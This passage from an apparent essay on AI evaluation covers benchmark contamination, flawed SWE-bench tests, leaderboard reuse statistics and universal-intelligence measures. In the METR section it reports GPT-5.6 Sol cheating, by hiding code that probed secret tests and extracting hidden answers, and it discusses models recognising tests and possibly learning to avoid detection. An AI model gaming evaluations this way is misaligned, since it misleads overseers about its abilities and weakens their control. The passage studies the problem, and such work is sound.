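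They then tested whether their method would have detected a leak. They trained four even smaller models on the published wording of 100 GSM8K problems, using four random seeds for each. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, compared with 100 unleaked problems. An auditor comparing the two wordings would see only the 6-point difference. They estimated that such an audit would miss 76 per cent of the leak's effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 50 to 113 per cent.

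On the science questions, a leak to one of these models raised accuracy by 49 points on the published version and by 51 points on a version with a reworded question and the same answer options, so the audit would not have detected it. Rewording the options as well reduced the gain to 24 points. These results show that a model can pass a rewording check and still get much of its score from having seen the test. The models were small and the leaks were deliberately concentrated, so the results don't show how much contamination adds to the scores of commercial systems.

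Rewriting can make a question harder, so a model may score lower on the new version even if it didn't memorize the original. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that models that hadn't seen the test scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the right ending for a passage. *RePro* (2026), which rewrites mathematics problems and verifies them by proof, reports that many models got worse but some improved on certain rewritten problems. A drop in score is evidence of memorization only if it is larger than the drop for a model that hasn't seen the test.

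After making this correction, Xiao and Cheng found that models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions still had an advantage of 18.7 points on the published wording. Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models by their scores on the original questions and again on the paraphrases, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. They conclude that contamination raises most models' scores by similar amounts and rarely changes their order.

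Opoku and Banahene's experiment weakens this evidence, because paraphrasing test questions leaves much of a leak's effect in place. Xiao and Cheng's comparison with newly generated questions is more convincing. The correlation was still 0.972, although their models come from older generations, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Even a correct ranking is not enough to infer ability from a score, because a leaderboard can have all its models in the right order while every score is ten points too high.

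### Practising the format and publishing the best variant

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still prepare the model for the test by training it on questions with the same layout, typical length and answer format. Some of what the model learns may be real skill, but the rest helps only on questions in that form.

Side results from Opoku and Banahene show how much the form of an answer can affect a score. They first cut off each GSM8K answer at 320 tokens and required the result in a fixed phrase, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 71 per cent. When they allowed 768 tokens and also accepted the boxed answers that the model tended to write, the same model scored 93 per cent on the same problems, so the first score was too low. A developer working under the first rules could therefore have gained many of those 22 points by training the model to write shorter answers and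 use the right phrase, without improving its arithmetic.

To detect this kind of fitting, the examiner has to change the format while keeping the problems. Opoku and Banahene did so with the science questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59 per cent when they counted the option text to which it assigned the highest probability as its answer, and 90 per cent when they asked it to write the letter of an option. Rewording alone is a poor check because a reworded question usually has the same format as the original. Xiao and Cheng found that models trained only on a benchmark's official practice questions had no advantage on the published wording, but the practice could have helped equally with both wordings.

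Developers can also fit a system to a test by selection, as in the earlier example of keeping the best of a thousand maze agents. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study by Singh and colleagues of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Some providers privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best result. The winning variant tends to be one that was lucky or had a style the voters happened to like, though it may also be the most capable. Luck raises the best score more when a provider tests more variants.

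The published score doesn't show how many variants lost. Someone has to keep a record of every attempt or retest the winner on new questions. Retesting with new voters removes the luck, but a style that suited the first voters will keep its advantage if the new ones share their tastes.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Contamination is only part of the problem with SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard measure of AI programming ability. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix. It succeeds if its code passes a set of hidden tests, some of which come from the original human fix.

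OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports the results of the company's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems it assembled in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

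The auditors ran an older model, o3, 64 times on the benchmark and picked out the 138 problems that it did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the problem never mentioned. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair failed if the programmer had chosen any other name. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. In one case, the original human repair fixed three faults, but the description mentioned only one. A further 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

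The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which a model had often failed. Tests that reject correct repairs cause such failures, so they will be unusually common among these problems. Across the whole benchmark, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent, are flawed. The share may be higher, because some of the other 362 problems may also have flaws, especially tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find.

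Overly strict tests give too low a score to a model that works only from the problem description. They lower the score much less for a model that has memorized the original fix, since it may also have memorized the arbitrary name that the test requires. OpenAI first noticed this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 added it after its written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

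To see whether other developers' models had also been exposed to the problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some repairs or problem statements, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

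This is good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the material. OpenAI also claims that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure instead of better programming, but it doesn't estimate how many points exposure adds, so the evidence for that claim is weaker.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Of these, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of all the public tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4 per cent, this figure describes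 the whole public set, though neither review looked at tasks that the filter had passed.

This time the auditors also found tests that favoured the model because they checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers picked this as the main flaw in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 per cent. The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3 per cent. By the agents' count only 531 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It could have passed them because the tests were lenient, because it guessed what a strict test required, or because it remembered the original code, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between these.

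### Earning credit without doing the task

A flawed test can give unearned credit by accident, but an agent that can run programs may also search for ways to get it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR records how long skilled people need for each of a range of software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A 50 per cent time horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon isn't how long the model can keep running.

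GPT-5.6 Sol often took another route to the reward. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. It detected more of it than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result then depended on how METR scored these attempts:

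| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three rows describe the same model and the same attempts. The first row puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. According to the last row, the model can handle tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

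None of the rules is satisfactory. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may give too low a figure, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempts as successes rewards skill at breaking into a marking system, when METR set out to measure whether the model can build the software it was asked for. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval in that row is so wide.

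METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

Examiners can detect exploits by reading each step the agent took instead of only checking whether it passed, but they catch only the exploits they recognize. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so a model's time horizon could change with the instructions even if its programming ability stayed the same.

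### Recognizing a test

Even an honest and correctly marked result predicts later performance only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test. If tests look different from ordinary use, the system can behave differently in them. Suppose every test maze has the examiner's logo in one corner. An agent could plan carefully when it sees the logo and follow the left-hand wall when it doesn't. Keeping the mazes secret or sampling them at random from the full class wouldn't reveal this if the examiner prints the logo on every maze.

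This can happen without the agent intending to deceive. If developers reward good behaviour mainly in settings that resemble tests, training shapes what the system does there and may have less influence elsewhere. The difference can also make a system score below its general ability. For example, an agent trained on easy practice mazes with the logo might plan less carefully in the test than in use.

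Current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. When GPT-5.2 added the `edit_only` parameter, its reasoning included "Hidden tests will check new behavior", although nobody using the software had asked for that parameter. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Both observations concern what the models wrote, and METR does not report how often either occurred. Neither case compares a model's behaviour on the same tasks with and without signs of a test, which would be needed to measure any change.

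Without that comparison, even an improvement is hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

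## What a hidden random sample of tasks can guarantee

Contamination and selection by score both depend on a connection between an agent and the particular tasks on its test. An examiner can remove that connection by waiting until the developers have handed over the agent, then drawing new tasks at random from the target class and keeping them secret. The average score on those tasks then comes with a limited guarantee that holds for every agent. The examiner doesn't need to know whether the agent plans, follows the left-hand wall or uses a table.

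### How far a random sample can mislead

Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the agent's scores, each between 0 and 1, on $n$ tasks drawn independently at random from the target class. The expected value of every $X_i$ is then $V_\mu$, the agent's performance on the whole class. The examiner sees only the average score $\bar X$ and wants to know how likely it is to exceed $V_\mu$ by $\varepsilon$ or more.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives an upper limit on that probability. The proof starts from the quantity $e^{s\sum (X_i - V_\mu)}$, where $s$ is any positive number. If the average is too high by $\varepsilon$, this quantity is at least $e^{sn\varepsilon}$. A quantity that is never negative reaches a level $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$. Because the draws are independent, the mean here is a product of $n$ factors, one per task, and Hoeffding proved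 that each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$. Therefore

$$\Pr[\bar X - V_\mu \ge \varepsilon] \le e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $s = 4\varepsilon$, which makes it $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument covers averages that are too low, so the limit for an error in either direction is twice as large:

$$\Pr[|\bar X - V_\mu| \ge \varepsilon] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

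To keep this probability below $\delta$, the examiner needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

tasks. For an error of at most 5 points with 95 per cent confidence, that comes to 738. Precision is expensive, since a margin of 1 point takes 18,445 tasks, while the 100 mazes of the original test give a margin of almost 14 points.

The size of the target class doesn't appear in the formula. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) warns that the number of test tasks needed for a fixed level of coverage rises exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. Both claims are correct, because the formula is for estimating an average rather than for achieving coverage. If tasks vary in ten features with ten settings each, trying every combination once takes ten billion tests, but estimating the average over all of them to within 5 points still takes 738.

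### A perfect score on 100 mazes

Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit than necessary for agents that make few mistakes. If the agent makes none, the examiner can calculate the limit directly. An agent that fails a share $p$ of all mazes solves 100 random ones in a row with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which drops to 5 per cent when $p$ is 2.95 per cent. After 100 successes, she can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the agent fails on no more than about 3 per cent of the class, which could still be some 16 million mazes. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, she needs 299 successes without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the limit after $n$ successes without a failure is $3/n$.

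The 95 per cent describes the procedure, not the particular agent. Suppose 10,000 developers each submit an agent that fails on 4 per cent of the mazes, and the examiner draws a new sample for each. About 170 of these agents will get a perfect score by luck and be certified as failing on less than 3 per cent. All of those certificates will be false, although the procedure went wrong in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. A customer who sees only the certificates should therefore ask how many agents took the test.

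### What the guarantee assumes

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that together justify inferring expected performance from a test score: the test data don't depend on the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. They add that weaker versions sometimes suffice, but usually with a wider margin of error or a larger sample.

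The examiner must first be able to sample the class. For five-by-five mazes, she can number all 557,568,000 and have a computer pick numbers at random. There is no such list of the tasks an office worker might face, let alone of all the environments relevant to general intelligence, and no agreement on how frequent each one is. If she draws from a database of past tasks instead, her guarantee covers only that database, just as it covers only mazes with her logo if every maze she draws carries it.

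Even a large test can contain samples that are not independent. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) describes a competition whose test set contained about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. If a model's success depends mainly on which person a recording came from, the effective sample size is closer to 7 than to 4,000. With a sample of seven, the margin is 51 points, which is too wide to be useful.

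The agent must also have been finished before anyone could use the sample to build or choose it. The certificate covers only that version. If a developer later updates the model, the old score is evidence about the new agent but does not certify it.

Finally, the guarantee applies only to the average score. Suppose an agent causes a serious accident on one task in 10,000. A sample of 738 tasks has a 93 per cent chance of containing no accident, yet a million uses would produce about a hundred. Ruling out a failure rate that high takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure. The examiner could penalize accidents more heavily, but this would widen the range of scores beyond the 0 to 1 that Hoeffding's formula assumes. If the range is a thousand times wider, the same absolute margin takes a million times as many tasks. An average also conceals where the failures are. Burden asks what we should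 make of a chess program that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur. We couldn't detect this weakness from the program's overall percentage of wins.

### Testing many systems on the same tasks

Good hidden tasks are expensive, so examiners use them again. Suppose 100 systems, each with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, take the same test of 1,000 items. Chance moves each score by a typical amount of

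$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 1.45 \text{ points}$$

The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top system should score about 73.6 per cent. On new items, its expected score is 70 per cent. If the systems tend to make the same mistakes, their scores rise and fall together, and the top score is expected to be closer to 70 per cent.

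To allow for this kind of reuse, the examiner only has to replace $2/\delta$ in the formula with $2k/\delta$, because the chance that at least one of $k$ scores is off by $\varepsilon$ can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. For a 5-point margin on every score at once, testing 100 systems takes 1,659 tasks and testing a million takes 3,501.

That calculation requires a list of systems that someone could have written down before anyone saw a score. In practice, developers see a score, change their system and submit again. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning a model's settings on the test set as common. Each possible series of scores may lead to a different next system, so developers might have submitted any of a far larger number of systems than they actually did.

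Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much a developer can raise her test score using only the scores of earlier submissions. Suppose a test has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. The developer submits random answer sheets and keeps those that score 50 per cent or better. She then answers each question as most of the retained sheets do. On average, these sheets are slightly better than chance on this test, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. By a normal approximation, 1,000 random sheets are enough to raise her score to about 61 per cent. She can do this without reading the questions, and she would still score about 50 per cent on new ones.

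The inflation in this attack grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. For systems fixed in advance, it grows only with $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$. In the worst case, adaptive reuse therefore inflates scores much more, even if the tasks stay secret.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose to control what the analyst learns from the hidden data, which they call the *holdout set*. She can do what she likes with a separate training set, but she can reach the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

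1. The analyst submits a question whose answer is an average between 0 and 1, such as the accuracy of a model.
2. The algorithm calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which the algorithm blurs with random noise, it returns the training average.
4. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
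5. Once the budget is gone, it answers no more questions.

As long as the analyst's models do about as well on the holdout as on the training set, she learns only that her training scores were roughly right. She learns more about the holdout only when she has overfitted, and the budget limits how often that can happen. The noise keeps any single holdout item from having much influence on an answer, a property called *differential privacy*.

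Dwork and colleagues prove that a large enough holdout guarantees, with a chosen probability, that all answers given before the budget runs out are within a chosen error of the truth. The required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, however the analyst chooses them.

They tested the method on 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50 per cent accurate. The analyst used half of the records for training and half as a holdout. She selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both halves and combined the 500 strongest by majority vote into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be more than 63 per cent accurate on both halves. Thresholdout eliminated this overfitting. In a second experiment, 20 attributes were informative about the label, and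 the analyst still found a good classifier.

Dwork and colleagues' proof is less useful for practical certification than their experiment suggests. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, an error of 5 points and 95 per cent confidence, their theorem requires a sample of about 69 million items. Drawing a new sample for every question would take only about 2.1 million. The theorem reduces the number of items needed when the number of questions is enormous, since a billion questions raise the requirement only to about 154 million. Dwork and colleagues say the parameters in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used less demanding ones in their experiment.

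### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder takes advantage of this. The host chooses a step size $\eta$, say 1 percentage point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. The host calculates the submission's error rate on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the displayed record by more than $\eta$, the host rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and displays it as the new record.
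3. If it doesn't, the host displays the old record again.

If the record is 20 per cent errors, a submission with 19.4 per cent leaves the displayed record unchanged, while one with 18.7 per cent changes it to 19. The random answer sheets in the attack rarely beat the record by a full step, so the developer can't tell which ones were slightly lucky.

The guarantee follows from counting. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the record can change only about $1/\eta$ times. A developer learns only when it changed and to what value, which limits the number of different histories she could see and hence the number of systems she might submit in response. The examiner can then treat all of these systems as if they had been on a list from the beginning. Let $R_t$ be the record displayed after $t$ submissions and $R^{*}_t$ the lowest true error rate among them. Blum and Hardt prove that

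$$\Pr\big[|R^{*}_t - R_t| > \varepsilon + \eta\big] \le \exp\!\big(-2\varepsilon^2 n + (1/\eta + 2)\ln(4t/\eta) + 1\big)$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are both 5 points, for a total margin of 10 points, this requires about 50,000 hidden items to cover 1,000 submissions at 95 per cent confidence. That is expensive but feasible. The margin applies only to the best score so far, so a developer whose submission fails to beat that score learns little about how good her system is.

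Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, using 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The ranking barely changed, so the Ladder did no harm there, but there was little overfitting for it to prevent.

Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the scores the Ladder releases, and recommends basing those scores on random resamples of the hidden data.

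### Rebuilding ImageNet

These results describe what could happen if developers made the worst possible use of their feedback. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two public test sets for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets to find out how much of the progress was real. They collected images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested old and new models on these images.

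Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 per cent on the smaller CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. That looks like overfitting, but the order of the models hardly changed, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Each point that later models gained on the old test images corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new ones. In the same comparison for CIFAR-10, the gain was 1.69 points. If the models had improved mainly by adapting to the old images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

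Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They asked paid workers which images showed a given object, then built three versions of the ImageNet test that differed in how often workers had selected the images. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the version with the most similar selection frequency, 3.2 points lower for the next version, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the images workers selected most often. All three versions contained correctly labelled pictures from the same website.

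The study can't exclude every kind of overfitting. As Recht and colleagues point out, reuse might have raised all the scores by a similar amount without changing their order or the slope. But the result is at least as troubling for certification as overfitting would have been. With 10,000 images, chance changes a score by about 1 point either way. A small, unintended difference in how people chose the images changed scores by about ten times as much, because nobody had defined the class of images precisely enough to sample it again.

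### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle avoids this difficulty because it usually splits one test set at random. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but the final ranking depends on the private part. Apart from chance differences, the gap between the two scores therefore measures how much participants have adapted their entries to the public part.

Roelofs and colleagues compared these scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and looked most closely at 34 that used plain accuracy. In most of the 34, the average gap was within 2 points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Five had larger gaps, but one had an uneven split and the other four had very small test sets or, like the brain recordings, very few independent sources. One public test set contained only 90 examples.

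The top tenth of submissions, which had the most opportunity to adapt, showed some signs of overfitting, typically worth less than 1 point. In many competitions the gaps were larger than chance alone would produce, though with hundreds of thousands of test examples even a tiny gap is statistically detectable. The study suggests 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against this kind of overfitting.

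Many tests of AI systems are far smaller. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organizers of the ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even if no one had learned anything from earlier scores, a guarantee that held for all 10,000 at once would have a margin of error of 25 percentage points.

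### Reuse with language models

Blum and Hardt suggested that reuse had done so little damage because researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words and so can't contain much information about particular test items.

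The researchers in this experiment were AI agents, which can be restarted with no memory. One agent developed a model with feedback from a validation set, the hidden data used to compare models. Another agent compressed the method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from the prompt and the training data. Across eight datasets, 32-token prompts were enough to recover most of the performance.

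In a second experiment, the developing agent learned only whether each submission had beaten the record. It did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The guarantee here is tight enough to use. With 5,000 validation examples, up to 50 submissions and at most seven new records, the margin is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 points for the seventh. All the margins hold simultaneously with 95 per cent confidence.

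The agents behaved differently when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on untouched data. So ordinary research habits offer some protection against overfitting, but a developer determined to win can abandon them.

Language-model leaderboards may also reveal more about their hidden items than older leaderboards did. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that a model can now set a record on any single task or on a weighted combination of several. Each of these criteria is another opportunity to learn about the hidden items. They prove that the Ladder's advantage disappears in the worst case once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of the logarithm of the number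 of submissions.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked copies of four real benchmarks. They submitted systems that sent each question to one of two language models at random, and combined the successful systems by majority vote. When the attacker could see only new records in the overall score, the final system came first on the reused data but not on new data in 49 per cent of trials. When the attacker could also see results that were best under some trade-off between tasks, this happened in 95 per cent of trials. The attack used up to 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often the problem arises in normal development.

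Direct evidence from current models is harder to interpret. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use software tools, with 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones. The paper warns against treating these gaps as proof of memorization. Even with a random split, a model that solves half of all tasks could easily show a 6-point gap by chance, and if the public tasks happened to be easier, nearly all models would do better on them.

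An examiner who has to certify one final system can avoid these uncertainties by drawing a new sample of tasks after development has ended. A sample of 738 new tasks gives the original margin of 5 points no matter how the developers used the old ones, provided that she can still sample from the class of tasks she wants to make a claim about.

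## Measuring intelligence as an average over all environments

A random sample supports a claim only about the class it comes from, and nobody has a list of the environments that matter for general intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoid choosing among environments by including every one that a computer program could simulate. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn it into a formula.

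### The formula

An environment is *computable* if a program can calculate the probability of each response it might give. A maze, a biased coin and a game of chess against a given program all qualify. Legg and Hutter require that the rewards in any one environment never add up to more than 1. There are infinitely many computable environments, so an average can't give them all the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter therefore give more weight to simpler ones.

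They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on some fixed computer, called the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A trillion coin tosses almost always have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will print them. The complexity of an environment, $K(e)$, is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, and the agent's *universal intelligence* is

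$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{e} 2^{-K(e)}\, V(\pi, e)$$

This formula is the same as the one for performance on a target class, except that $2^{-K(e)}$ replaces the frequency $\mu(e)$ and the weights may add up to less than 1.

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle that we should favour the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. IQ tests already rely on it. The obvious continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments count for more.

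An intelligent agent won't do well in every environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty \$10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person says yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Averaging performance over many environments keeps this kind of luck from counting as intelligence.

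The measure seems to leave no particular test to overfit. No table can list the right actions for infinitely many environments, and specialized systems score badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, would score almost nothing because it could only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter point out that a very basic learner, which only records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation, would score higher.

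### Why one environment is not enough

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that no single deterministic environment could measure intelligence on its own. In any deterministic environment $e$, a deterministic agent $A$ takes a fixed sequence of actions $a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots$. Another agent $B$ can perform the same actions in order while ignoring everything it observes, like a player who walks through a maze from memory with her eyes shut. Because $e$ responds to the same actions in the same way, $B$ earns exactly the same total reward as $A$.

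The proof works only if the environment is deterministic. If the environment began by drawing a maze at random, $B$ wouldn't know which moves to make. We can even treat $\Upsilon$ as the expected reward in one random environment, which first draws $e$ with probability $2^{-K(e)}$ and then behaves like $e$. A good test therefore needs variation that the agent can't predict, which can come from many environments or from a single one that changes.

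### Where the weight falls

Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and an agent could earn a reward of 1 in each.

| Complexity | Weight | Share of available score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 79.5% |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 19.9% |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.6% |

An agent that succeeds in the two simpler environments and fails completely in the most complex one earns 160/161 of the available score, or 99.4 per cent, while an agent that succeeds only in the most complex one earns 0.6 per cent.

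Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less carry about 95 per cent of the weight. Other weights would have the same problem. Because they must add up to at most 1, all but a finite number of environments must share less than any given amount, however small. Hibbard, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, objects that we don't judge people this way.

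This makes overfitting possible again, because a developer who knew the reference machine could concentrate on the few simplest environments and ignore the rest. In principle, a finite table can come as close as we like to the score of *any* agent by copying that agent's actions for the first $T$ steps and then doing nothing. Since the total reward in each environment is limited, the reward the table misses after step $T$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

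Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They replied to critics who raised Block's lookup machine that an agent with a very high $\Upsilon$ works well in a huge range of environments, and that they don't care whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. This doesn't answer Hibbard, who objects that the score hardly depends on the harder environments.

Complexity differs from difficulty, which partly answers Hibbard's objection. Legg and Hutter describe a highly complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing performs perfectly. A fairly short program can pose a hard problem by multiplying two huge prime numbers and requiring the agent to find the factors. But an environment specified in 4 bits has little room for anything demanding, so the objection still holds for the environments that carry most of the weight.

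### Hibbard's hierarchy

Hibbard replaces the weighted sum with a sequence of increasingly hard sets of environments. In each round, the agent and the environment each write down a 0 or a 1, and the agent wins if the two match. The environment is a machine with a limited number of internal states that chooses its next bit based on its current state and the agent's last bit. The agent passes if it wins every round from some point on. Its intelligence is the largest $m$ for which it passes against every machine with up to $m$ states.

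Level 1 has only four machines to beat. One always writes 0, one always writes 1, one copies the agent's previous bit and one writes the opposite of that bit. An agent that can't learn to predict all four has an intelligence of zero.

Hibbard's second complaint about the Legg–Hutter measure is that it counts rewards from the first step, and so penalizes an agent for mistakes it makes while learning. His guessing game avoids this because early mistakes don't affect the level. He records how many rounds the agent needs as a separate, finer score.

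He proves that every level is attainable by describing an agent that reaches it:

1. The agent starts with a list of all machines with up to $m$ states.
2. It guesses whatever the first machine on the list would write next.
3. After each round, it crosses out every machine that would have written a different bit.
4. If the list is ever empty, it writes 0 from then on.

Every wrong guess removes at least one machine, so against an opponent on the list the agent can make only finitely many mistakes.

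The agent in the proof is fitted to its test about as closely as an agent can be. It carries a list of the test's environments and gives up when it meets one that isn't on the list. Hibbard's measure describes the agent accurately, since the score covers only levels up to $m$, but passing level $m$ is no evidence that the agent can adapt beyond it. The measure is also hard to apply. There are about $10^{27}$ ways to specify a machine with ten states, and failure against any one of them caps the agent's level, however well it does against the others. An examiner who stops after a million rounds also can't be sure that the agent won't make another mistake later.

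### Why the environments can't count equally

A more obvious remedy would be to give every environment the same weight, at least within some finite set. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which Legg and Hutter attribute to David Wolpert, show that all agents can then have the same average score, in which case the test couldn't distinguish between them.

If all environments counted equally, an agent would learn nothing from experience, just as the examiner who thought all patterns of success and failure equally likely learned nothing from 100 solved mazes. Suppose each environment is a sequence of three bits, and the agent has to guess each bit before seeing it. If all eight sequences count equally, the next bit is as likely to be 0 as 1, whatever came before. Every agent therefore averages 50 per cent, whether it expects patterns to continue, expects them to break or ignores them.

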